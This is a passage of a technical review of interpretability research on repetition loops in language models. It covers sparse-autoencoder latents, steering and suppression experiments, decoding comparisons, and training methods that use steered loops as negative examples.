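| Phrase | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Phrase | 15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Sentence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentence | 15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A researcher should fix the threshold for separation before looking at the results. One possible rule is that a latent's highest activation for any other unit must be less than a tenth of its lowest activation for the target unit. Latent A passes as a word latent, because 0.3 is less than a tenth of 3.2. It also passes the check on distance, because with four copies its activation is 4.1 for a word that returns after 16 words but 0.2 for a sentence whose words return after the same distance.

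Latent B is mixed. It tracks m, the number of words up to and including the final "gold" that match an earlier stretch, and its activation is 5m / (m + 3). With two copies, it reaches 1.3 for the word, 2.9 for the phrase and 4.2 for the sentence (m = 16), which could make it look like a sentence latent. With eight copies and no gap, it reaches 3.5 for the word (m = 7) and 4.5 for the phrase, so eight copies of the phrase activate it more than two copies of the sentence. With a gap, extra copies don't lengthen the match, so B stays the same across each of those rows.

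In such a table, a latent that responds to any word that has occurred before would have similar values in all six rows. A latent that responds only to a word that repeats the one just before it would be active only in the first row.

Artificial copies resemble the prompted loops in Mahaut and Franzon, so testing only on copies could miss a latent specific to spontaneous loops. The researcher should also collect spontaneous loops, sort them by the length of the repeated unit and check whether they give the same pattern.

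### Counting the loops that steering produces

The second half of the test is to amplify each latent and classify the resulting loops. Under Mahaut and Franzon's definition of a cycle, an output loops with length n if, from some point on, every token is the same as the token n places later. The smallest such n is the length of the repeated unit. A program can then count a loop as a word loop if the unit is one word, as a sentence loop if the unit contains at least one complete sentence, and as a phrase loop otherwise. The program should tolerate small changes in spelling between copies.

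Strong steering can itself cause loops. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a way to steer with latents tied to reasoning strategies, lowering the strength until the output stops repeating. Tests of repetition latents should therefore also steer with random directions and unrelated latents, matching the size of the push at several strengths.

These **invented** results come from 300 outputs per row, all from prompts without repetition and at one strength.

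| Direction added | Word loops | Phrase loops | Sentence loops | No loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 2% | 96% |
| Random, same length | 3% | 2% | 2% | 93% |
| Latent A | 41% | 3% | 2% | 54% |
| Latent B | 18% | 22% | 27% | 33% |

Latent A now meets both conditions. It raises the rate of word loops from 3 to 41 percent and leaves the rates of phrase and sentence loops within a percentage point of those for the random direction. Latent B raises all three rates. The words in A's loops still need checking, because a latent that only promotes particular words could produce a similar row. Gemma's latent 14137 might produce such a row, but it would probably be inactive on the loops of "gold" in the table of activations.

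Prompts without repetition give a model little to copy, so they may understate the effect of a latent that supports copying. A second round of tests can use prompts that already contain two copies of a word, phrase or sentence, and measure how often the model writes a third.

Repeating both halves with another SAE would show whether the categories depend on the SAE. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs with the same number of latents but either 50 or 100 active at a time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it provides SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents, but the number of active latents also differs, so any change in the categories could come from either difference. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

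A further test could check whether the model uses the same components to continue word, phrase and sentence loops. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for models that read protein sequences. They hid one amino acid in a repeated segment and had the model fill it in from the other copy. In one task the two copies were identical, and in another they differed by mutations. For each task, they looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance with everything else disabled.

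In one of the models, ESM-3, the circuit for identical copies needed about 14 percent of the components and the circuit for mutated copies about 17 percent. Pomerants and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other task. The circuit for mutated copies handled identical copies at least as well as the circuit for identical copies did, but the circuit for identical copies could not fully handle mutated ones. The same cross-test between word loops and sentence loops would show whether one mechanism serves both, and the result could be just as one-sided.

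## Suppressing loops by turning latents down

Amplifying a latent can produce loops that the model would never produce by itself. Suppressing the latent tests more directly whether the model's own loops depend on it, because if they do, they should become rarer. Suppression could also be a practical remedy for looping, provided that the model can still write well and repeat text when it should.

### Ways to turn a latent down

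Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 at a token inside a loop and 0 at an ordinary token. The table shows the coefficient on the latent's decoder direction after each operation, ignoring everything else in the residual stream.

| Operation | Token in the loop | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract 8 times the direction | −3 | −8 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
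| Clamp to −20 where active | −20 | 0 |
| Multiply the activation by −2 | −10 | 0 |
| Add 0.01 times the direction | 5.01 | 0.01 |

*Qwen-Scope* suppresses latents by subtraction. In one example, suppressing a latent for Chinese removed stray Chinese text from an English answer. But strong steering can itself cause loops, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes for models steered from English to Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B, strong steering became increasingly unstable through the middle and later layers, and repetition was especially high at the largest strengths. Subtracting too much to stop one loop could therefore cause another.

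Clamping a latent to 0 is almost the same as clamping it to 0.01. The last row leaves the latent fully active, even though it looks similar to the clamp to 0.01.

### The case for negative values

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They clamped latents to a fixed negative value only where the latents were active. Multiplying the activations by a negative number instead removed about as much knowledge but had more side effects.

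In their main example, they clamped a latent for evolution and natural selection while the model answered a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent clamped to 0, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. This probability began to fall at clamps of −10 to −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. The latent's highest activation on the biology questions was 10.88, so the effective clamp pushed the residual stream about twice as far in the opposite direction.

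Farrell and colleagues conclude that negative values are necessary and that clamping to zero is ineffective. The experiment they cite covers one latent and one question, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

They also checked whether a negative clamp works only by disrupting the model. Whenever one of the chosen biology latents was active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent to a large negative value instead. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge than clamping the biology latents and damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text more. In the older Gemma-2B, the random latents worked just as well as the biology latents. The SAE may have served only to detect the topic there, after which almost any large change to the activations would have prevented a correct answer. A study that stops loops with negative clamps would need the same control.

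### What 0.01 means

Yao and colleagues disagree with Farrell and colleagues about how to suppress a behaviour. They report that setting the activation to 0.01, a small positive value, reduced repetition without harming the model. They recommend negative values for removing dangerous knowledge and small positive values for changing behaviour.

It is not entirely clear how they applied the 0.01. In their discussion, they write of "setting the activation value", which describes a clamp. But their only formula for steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction, and the main text describes suppression as reducing "the steering coefficient". If 0.01 is the coefficient in that formula, the operation is the one in the last row of the table and does almost nothing. With a direction of length 1 and the average residual vector lengths that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured, it would change the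 residual vector by about 0.03 percent of its length in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

A third possibility is that 0.01 means 1 percent of the latent's original activation, since Yao and colleagues describe amplification as 1.5 to 2 times "the original activation level". Scaling it down that far would remove nearly all of the latent's contribution, as a clamp does.

The paper's wording suggests a clamp. Its results do too, because adding 0.01 times a direction is very unlikely to halve a repeat score. Readers can check this in the code that Yao and colleagues published.

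If Yao and colleagues clamped the latents to a small positive value, they got good results from practically the same operation as setting them to zero, which had no effect in Farrell and colleagues' experiment. Yao and colleagues don't report results for zero or negative values, so no side-by-side comparison supports their recommendation.

Both results could still be right, because the two behaviours may differ in how far the model's preferred token leads the alternatives. In the bat question, the right answer had a probability above 0.99, so its logit was at least 4.6 points above that of any other answer. Removing one latent's contribution may not close such a gap. The lead can be much smaller at the start of a loop. If the token that begins the first repeat leads by 0.5 points and the latent adds 0.8 points to that token's lead, clamping the latent to zero prevents the loop. After several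 copies, self-reinforcement may have raised the lead to 6 points, and the same clamp would not stop the loop. Starting the clamp only after two or three copies would show whether it can also stop a loop that is already running.

### Results by layer

Yao and colleagues suppressed the same latents they had amplified, again starting with the most influential 10 percent. The table gives the average repeat scores. The last two columns compare the unsteered score with the score after suppressing all the latents.

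| Model and layer | Enumeration: unsteered | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% | All | Academic | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
| GPT2-small, 11 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 24 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.17 |
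| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.14 |

The score fell substantially on enumeration questions in five of the six layers, most in layer 9 of GPT2-small. It hardly changed on the other two sets. Yao and colleagues say that those sets lacked repetition to remove. This is plausible because scores of 0.15 to 0.25 are normal for text without loops.

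The unsteered scores give a rough idea of the noise. A model's unsteered score shouldn't depend on the layer being studied, yet Llama's score on everyday questions is 0.19 in one row and 0.15 in the other, so changes of up to 0.04 can occur by chance. The changes on academic and everyday questions are all at most 0.03, as is the final drop in layer 22 of Gemma.

That layer is striking because amplifying its latents had raised the enumeration score by 0.40, the second-largest rise of the six. The top-ranked 10 percent of latents had also produced more than half of the rise under amplification, but suppressing them had little effect in most layers. In layer 9 of GPT2-small, for example, they account for 0.04 of the total drop of 0.18. This may be because some of the latents are rarely active when the model repeats itself without steering, and clamping an inactive latent to zero changes nothing.

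In layer 24 of Gemma, suppressing the top 10 percent, probably a single latent, *raised* the score from 0.29 to 0.36. The rise may be due to chance, though it is larger than the differences between the unsteered scores. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) offers the possible explanation that steering suppresses likely continuations, and the model may then fall back on repetitive sequences. Another possibility is that the latent normally reduces repetition, like the latents in GPT-2 Small that lower the probability of a token that has already occurred.

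Yao and colleagues report a control group for amplification but not for suppression. A fair control group would consist of latents about as active on the same questions as the suppressed ones, since clamping a randomly chosen latent would usually do nothing. Suppressing any latents that the model uses to write lists might produce the same drop on enumeration questions. Many of the suppressed latents have labels about names, dates and numbers, and a model that has trouble writing names may end a list before it can loop.

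### Comparison with decoding rules

Changing the decoding rule is a much simpler way to avoid loops, so Yao and colleagues compared suppression with greedy decoding, beam search, top-p sampling and top-k sampling. Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most likely ones and is unrelated to the Top-k rule inside an SAE.

The paper's results table shows improvements in repeat score next to small arrows. For Gemma on enumeration questions, the printed improvement is 0.18, the difference between suppression (0.13) and beam search (0.31), which is the worst of the four rules. All eight printed improvements use the worst rule as the reference. The following table recomputes them against the best rule.

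| Model and questions | Best decoding rule | Its score | Suppression | Improvement over best | Printed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, enumeration | Top-k and top-p | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gemma, academic | Top-k | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gemma, everyday | Greedy | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Llama, enumeration | Top-k and top-p | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama, academic | Greedy | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
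| Llama, everyday | Greedy | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| GPT2-small, enumeration | Top-k | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT2-small, academic | Top-p | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| GPT2-small, everyday | Top-p | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.01 | none |

Suppression still has the lowest score in seven of the nine rows, but the average improvement is only about 0.04. On GPT2-small's enumeration questions, where greedy decoding was most repetitive (0.36), top-k sampling alone does as well as suppression. The larger improvements come from sets on which greedy decoding scored only about 0.2, so there can't have been many loops to remove.

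Llama's baseline output on academic questions was much more repetitive with top-k sampling (0.36) than with greedy decoding (0.21), which is odd because sampling usually makes text more varied. Yao and colleagues don't give values for k or p, so this is hard to check.

For every model and every set of questions, the suppression score in this comparison is lower than any score in the results by layer. GPT2-small scores 0.13 on enumeration questions here, but its lowest score was 0.19 in layer 9 and 0.22 in layer 11. The greedy scores are close to the earlier unsteered ones, so something about the suppressed runs must have changed. Yao and colleagues may have suppressed latents in both layers at once or combined suppression with sampling.

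One of their examples suggests that they used sampling. With all the latents in layer 9 suppressed, GPT2-small gave three different answers to the same request, whereas greedy decoding would have produced the same answer each time. If the runs in the comparison also used sampling, part of the improvement over greedy decoding comes from sampling. Running each decoding rule with and without suppression would separate the effect of sampling from that of suppression.

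### Why low perplexity doesn't show quality

Yao and colleagues used perplexity to check that suppression hadn't damaged the model. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Low perplexity means predictable text. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on real text. Yao and colleagues must have measured it on generated text, because in their comparison the same model has a different perplexity under each decoding rule, and the decoding rule would make no difference on a fixed text.

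Loops improve the perplexity of generated text because they are so predictable. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, which gives a perplexity of 5. It then gets stuck in a loop and adds 80 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each. The perplexity of the whole text falls to 1.4.

GPT2-small shows this pattern on all three sets of questions. Beam search gave the highest repeat scores (0.46, 0.53 and 0.51) and the lowest perplexities (7.66, 6.88 and 4.39). With suppression, perplexity rose to between 14.53 and 23.14, which could mean less repetition, worse writing or both.

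Yao and colleagues also wrongly write that Gemma's perplexity on academic questions "even increased", and present this as further support for the method. Their table shows that it fell from 54.14 with greedy decoding to 8.84 with suppression. The high starting value is puzzling, since greedy decoding chooses the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Farrell and colleagues used better checks, which loops in the output can't distort. They measured how much each intervention worsened the model's predictions on 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text, and they tested the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

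### Two case studies on answer quality

Yao and colleagues also looked at a few individual answers from Llama-3.1-8B. In the first case study, they suppressed ten latents for names in layer 24 and asked one question from each of their three sets. They conclude that some repetition disappeared and that answer quality was unaffected.

The first question was a request for as many names beginning with "A" as possible, and it included Alice, Ann and Andrew. Without suppression, the model looped through Arthur, Adam, Alan, Alex, Anthony and Andrew. With suppression, it wrote Anna and then a request for the user to send more names. The repeat score fell from 0.62 to 0.13, but the number of new names also fell, from five to one. One would expect both drops if suppressing latents for names makes names harder for the model to write.

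The other two answers had no loop before suppression, but both became more informative with it. The model gave the location of the Golden Gate Bridge instead of calling it a tourist attraction, and began to state Lagrange's mean value theorem instead of praising it. These improvements could easily be due to chance, because there was only one answer per condition.

The second case study tests whether suppression removes knowledge. Yao and colleagues suppressed six latents related to Rome and the Vatican, then asked the model where in Rome the Vatican is. The model still placed it on the west bank of the Tiber. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that setting the latents to a small positive value preserves knowledge.

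The result also fits the view of Farrell and colleagues that clamping to about zero is too weak to remove anything. If the model can still answer questions about the Vatican without its Vatican latents, the information must come from other latents or from the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture. The same could be true of repetition. Yao and colleagues would need to show, on many questions, that the clamp removes one behaviour and leaves the other intact in the same model.

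The case studies may also have little bearing on the latents in the main results. Yao and colleagues call all ten latents in the first case study repetition latents, and three of the six in the second, but none of these thirteen appears in their lists of latents that passed the search in Llama's layer 24.

When asked for famous English songs, GPT2-small without suppression listed "The Godfather" repeatedly. With suppression, all three of its answers avoided the loop, but one drifted off topic after naming two songs and another credited "Gone With the Wind" to Eminem. These mistakes may not be due to the suppression, since GPT2-small is an old, small model that often gets facts wrong. But they show that an answer with a low repeat score can still be wrong or off topic.

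### The cost to wanted repetition

None of these tests requires the model to repeat anything. The Qwen Team found that their repetition latents were also active in benign repetition, so suppressing them could prevent a model from quoting a contract clause accurately or using the same variable name throughout a program. Such damage could even lower the repeat score and look like an improvement, because a model that changes a name at each mention repeats itself less.

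Clamping a latent only where it is active, as Farrell and colleagues did, protects text that doesn't repeat, but not quotations, where repetition is appropriate. To protect those too, the clamp would need a second condition, such as applying only when there is a third consecutive copy that the user hasn't asked for.

To measure how much suppression harms wanted repetition, one can give the model passages to quote, lists to copy and sentences to repeat exactly five times, then count the exact matches with and without suppression. The result should be reported with the share of loops removed at the same strength. An intervention that eliminates 80 percent of loops and 2 percent of correct quotations may be worth using, but one that eliminates half of both probably isn't.

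### Steering without an autoencoder

Researchers can find, without an SAE, a direction that reduces repetition. A dense steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples, and it usually involves many latents. In *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a vector on models that generate proteins as strings of amino acids. Two of the researchers, Di Wang and Lijie Hu, had also worked on the repeat curse study.

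Protein models get stuck repeating short patterns such as AGAGAG or single amino acids, as in AAAAAA. Repetitive proteins also tend to fold badly, so a vector computed from a simple comparison of repetitive and varied proteins would mix the two properties. It might improve folding without reducing repetition, or the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by matching the two sets. They scored each protein for variety (R, where higher means less repetition) and for how reliably it should fold (U, based on the confidence of the structure predictor AlphaFold). They then chose a varied set D⁺ and a repetitive set D⁻ that differed as much as possible in R but hardly at all in U. In one of their examples, each set had 100 proteins, selected from 10,000 candidates. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations φ at one layer:

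v = mean of φ over D⁺ − mean of φ over D⁻

They added α times this vector at every step of generation.

The table shows results for ProtGPT2, which generates one token at a time, like a text model. The vector here comes from CATH, a database of natural proteins.

| Method | R, from scratch | U, from scratch | R, from a given start | U, from a given start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.728 | 0.621 | 0.836 | 0.704 |
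| Repetition penalty | 0.780 | 0.622 | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Switching off neurons | 0.719 | 0.610 | 0.836 | 0.709 |
| Vector from a linear classifier | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Matched steering vector | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.743 |

The matched vector gave the best results on both scores. The benefit was smaller when the model continued the first tenth of a natural protein, probably because it repeated itself less there. Switching off individual neurons, the closest of these methods to suppressing latents, made almost no difference in ProtGPT2. It helped somewhat in a second model, ESM-3, but only when that model wrote proteins from scratch. The best strengths were around α = 1 to 2. Beyond that, repetition stopped falling and the proteins folded less reliably.

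The rise in U is a little suspicious, because the two sets were supposed to be equal in U. In the example with 100 proteins per set, the varied proteins were natural and the repetitive ones came from a model. The vector may therefore partly represent the difference between natural and generated proteins, which would explain why it improves folding as well as variety.

This result may not carry over to text. Proteins are built from only 20 amino acids, and Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all repetitive failures were of the two types above. Text models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and also repeat whole sentences and ideas. Text also has no counterpart to AlphaFold, and users sometimes want long exact copies. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) applies the same kind of vector to fiction, using the difference between Joseph Conrad's prose and degenerate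 passages, but it targets drifting plots, incoherent language and replies in the voice of an assistant, not loops.

The main comparison in the protein work didn't include SAE latents among its baselines, so the results don't show that dense vectors are better than latents. In speech recognition, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tried to stop the model Whisper from transcribing speech in recordings that contain none. Steering a group of latents reduced the rate of such transcripts from 72.6 to 14.1 percent in the small version of the model, and it consistently outperformed steering with a dense vector. They used a classifier to choose the latents and turned some up and others down, so their method is closer to a custom-made vector than to clamping a few suspected latents.

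The most useful part of the protein study for work on text may be the way it matched its two sets. A researcher could compare loops with *wanted* repetition, such as quotations and refrains, and match the two sets for repeat score and length of the repeated unit. The difference between their average activations would then contain less of what loops and wanted repetition have in common. Subtracting that vector might stop loops with less damage to copying, and the exact-match test would show whether it does.

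## Using steered loops as training examples

Suppressing a latent during generation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the intervention has to run every time someone uses the model. Training can make the change permanent. During training, the Qwen Team turned up the repetition latents to steer Qwen3 models into loops, and used those loops as examples of what to avoid.

### Why ordinary training rarely corrects loops

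In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a set of prompts and a program scores them. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The update can discourage loops only if some of the answers contain them. If the model loops in one answer out of 1,000 and writes 16 answers per prompt, only about 1.6 percent of prompts will produce a loop. In its announcement of the Qwen-Scope project, Alibaba Cloud gives this rarity as the reason for producing loops deliberately.

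The Qwen Team built on a method called DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong introduced in *DAPO* (2025). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers. DAPO compares the reward rᵢ of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G)

The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage, which every token in the answer shares. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping discourages the update from moving a token's probability above 1.28 times or below 0.8 times its old value.

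An older method, GRPO, uses the same advantages but averages over the tokens of each answer first, so a token in a long answer counts for less. DAPO weights all tokens in the group equally, partly because GRPO failed to penalise the gibberish and repeated words that often appeared in very long answers. If the group contains a loop that runs to the length limit, that loop therefore has a large influence under DAPO.

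If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, calls this the most fundamental way learning stalls. The full version of DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts, a step called dynamic sampling. The Qwen Team switched off dynamic sampling because it made training steps longer and less predictable, which makes their results harder to interpret.

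### Adding one steered answer to each group

For each prompt, the algorithm in *Qwen-Scope* works as follows:

1. The current model writes G − 1 answers as usual.
2. It writes one more answer while the program adds α times the repetition direction to the residual stream at every generation step.
3. The program scores all G answers with the same reward function and computes their advantages.
4. The update uses the whole group, including the steered answer.

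*Qwen-Scope* doesn't define the reward or give values for G and α. The following example uses the rewards from *DAPO*, where a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and an answer that reaches the length limit loses another point. A loop that reaches the limit without giving a result therefore scores −2.

For example, a group of five answers might contain four correct answers and one steered loop. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2, so their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 1.2. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 1.2 = 0.5, and the loop has an advantage of (−2 − 0.4) / 1.2 = −2. The update makes the correct answers more probable and the loop less probable. If all five answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of zero.

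| Group of five | Correct answers | Wrong answers without a loop | Steered loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct | 0 | – | – |
| 4 correct, 1 loop | 0.50 | – | −2.00 |
| 4 correct, 1 wrong | 0.50 | −2.00 | – |
| 3 correct, 1 wrong, 1 loop | 0.79 | −0.79 | −1.58 |
| 4 wrong, 1 loop | – | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 4 wrong, 1 loop, no length penalty | – | 0 | 0 |

The loop also affects the other answers in its group. It reduces the penalty on an ordinary wrong answer from 2.00 to 0.79, and if all the other answers are wrong, the update makes them *more* probable because they ended. Without a length penalty, a loop scores the same as any other wrong answer, so a group with no correct answers provides no training signal. *DAPO* also tested a filter that excludes answers cut off at the length limit from the update. That filter would remove nearly every endless loop, so anyone repeating the experiment needs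 to know whether the Qwen Team used it.

The algorithm doesn't check whether the steered answer loops. If the model answers correctly despite the steering, the update rewards that answer. This could happen more often as training makes the model less prone to loops while α stays the same.

The steered answer also breaks a usual rule of this kind of training, that answers should come from the current model with only small deviations. Steering may start a loop with a token that the unsteered model would almost never write, and making that token even less probable changes little. Once the loop is running, self-reinforcement makes the unsteered model likely to continue it too, so the update may mainly teach the model to leave loops rather than to avoid starting them. Counting answers that begin to repeat and then recover would help separate the two effects.

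Clipping depends on each token's old probability, and *Qwen-Scope* doesn't specify whether that probability comes from the steered or the unsteered model. If it comes from the steered model, clipping would cancel the update for the tokens that steering had made much more probable.

### Why the Qwen Team trained on bad answers

The Qwen Team first tried to steer towards good answers, to give the model better examples to learn from. They gave this up because steering alone couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps. It could also make the text less fluent, and the model might have learned to imitate the unnatural wording. Loops are easier to induce than correct reasoning, and poor fluency matters less in text that the model learns to avoid. But if all the steered loops shared some odd wording, the model might learn to avoid the wording instead of the repetition.

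The other option was to penalise the repetition latents directly. In a separate experiment, the Qwen Team had done this with latents for particular languages, to stop models from switching language by mistake. While fine-tuning on example answers, they minimised

L = L_text + λ · average of Σₛ max(0, fₛ(x) − mⱼ)

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the example answers. For a text in language j, fₛ(x) is the pre-activation value of a latent s for the unwanted language, and mⱼ is that latent's average in language j. The penalty applies only when fₛ(x) exceeds mⱼ. With the larger of two training sets, this method reduced the share of answers with stray Chinese from 0.81 to 0.22 percent in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.96 to 0.66 percent in Qwen3-8B.

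The same penalty would be risky for repetition, because the repetition latents are also active when a model quotes something correctly. Scoring whole answers avoids this problem in principle, since an answer that repeats the question on request can still get a high reward. But the rewards only preserve correct copying if some training prompts ask for it, and *Qwen-Scope* reports no separate test of copying.

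### Fewer loops and mixed benchmark scores

The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. All three had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. During reinforcement learning, the team tracked the repeat ratio on about 10,000 held-out prompts.

Training with steered loops sharply reduced the repeat ratio early on in all three models, and the ratio kept falling to a very low level. Ordinary DAPO reduced it only modestly at best. *Qwen-Scope* plots these ratios but doesn't tabulate them. The models produced the held-out answers without steering, so learning to avoid steered loops also reduced the loops that occur without steering.

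The next table gives the benchmark scores before reinforcement learning, after ordinary DAPO and after DAPO with steered loops, in that order.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.78 / 41.83 / 41.67 | 48.40 / 48.55 / 48.40 | 51.75 / 51.43 / 52.23 |
| Flores (translation) | 28.47 / 29.44 / 31.06 | 38.18 / 38.32 / 38.74 | 40.91 / 40.87 / 40.84 |
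| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 39.66 / 39.99 / 40.93 | 61.02 / 60.85 / 61.97 | 70.16 / 69.53 / 69.21 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 34.62 / 36.12 / 34.88 | 48.00 / 47.12 / 47.12 | 48.12 / 48.38 / 48.75 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 42.29 / 40.10 / 40.42 | 71.04 / 70.42 / 68.96 | 71.98 / 72.29 / 71.25 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 46.80 / 46.48 / 52.36 | 70.12 / 70.96 / 72.40 | 76.56 / 77.64 / 82.40 |

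The largest gains are on MGSM, where the 30B model's score rose from 76.56 to 82.40 with steered loops but only to 77.64 with ordinary training. Fewer loops could explain part of this, because a looping answer never reaches a result. But eliminating a loop can correct at most one answer, so this could explain the whole gain of 5.84 points only if at least 5.84 percent of the model's MGSM answers looped before training. That would be a lot for a failure the Qwen Team describe as rare, and they don't report how often the models looped on MGSM.

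Another possible explanation for the MGSM gains is that steered loops let the model learn from prompts it already answered correctly every time. In the ordinary run, the model learned nothing from these prompts because all its answers earned the same reward, and dynamic sampling, which would have replaced them with other prompts, was switched off. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested this idea without an SAE. It had the model write wrong answers on instruction, then added them to groups in which every answer had earned the same reward. This improved overall benchmark performance, although the benefit depended on how the wrong answers were made. The MGSM gains may therefore have little to do with repetition.

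On IFEval, all three models scored lower after training with steered loops than before reinforcement learning. The 8B model's score fell from 71.04 to 68.96, while ordinary training lowered it to 70.42. Some IFEval prompts ask the model to repeat the request before answering, so the drop could mean the model had become worse at repeating text when asked. Scores for each type of instruction would show whether it had. The drop could also be due to chance, since *Qwen-Scope* reports no repeated training runs.

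### Training on loops without an autoencoder

The Qwen Team compared training with steered loops to training without added loops, but not to training with loops from another source. Their results are good evidence that examples of loops help, but weaker evidence that the loops need to come from repetition latents. Other latents might work too, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's latent for metaphysical questions also caused word loops in Qwen3-1.7B under strong steering.

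Other developers have reduced loops substantially without an SAE. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) uses loops that the model generates on its own at low temperatures, where they are most common. A program looks for text that repeats at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters, then finds the first token of the first repeat. Training makes that token less likely than up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions at that point, while keeping its other predictions close to the original.

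*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, applied the method to six models. The loss pushes each alternative's logit up until it exceeds the loop token's logit by 2. Training stops early, once about 35 percent of the alternatives are more probable than the loop token. Liquid AI had found that longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after |
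|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.9% | 1% |
| Jais-3-0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% |
| Jais-3-7B | 14.1% | 1.5% |
| Jais-3-375B-A23B | 5.4% | 1.9% |

The first two rows come from Liquid AI and the others from *Jais 3*. Across the six Jais models, the average rate fell from 13.8 to 1.2 percent, and then to 0.6 percent after reinforcement learning without steered loops.

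Reinforcement learning can also reduce loops if the reward penalises repetition and loops are common enough. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the loop rate was 14.98 percent after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 4.32 percent after training that used looping answers as the rejected examples, and to 0.36 percent after reinforcement learning with a penalty on repeated n-grams. At 4.32 percent, about half of all groups of 16 answers would contain a loop, so the penalty would often have applied. *DeLoop* (2026) similarly trains AI agents that repeat the same action, using the repeated action as the rejected example and the first later action that breaks the loop as the preferred one.

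These projects used different models, prompts and detection rules, so their figures can't show whether steering works better or worse. A direct comparison would train the same Qwen3 model several times and change only the source of the extra answer in each group. The extra answer could come from:

- steering with the repetition latents
- steering with an unrelated latent that causes loops equally often
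- the model's own loops at low temperature
- a program that copies a sentence from a normal answer until the length limit

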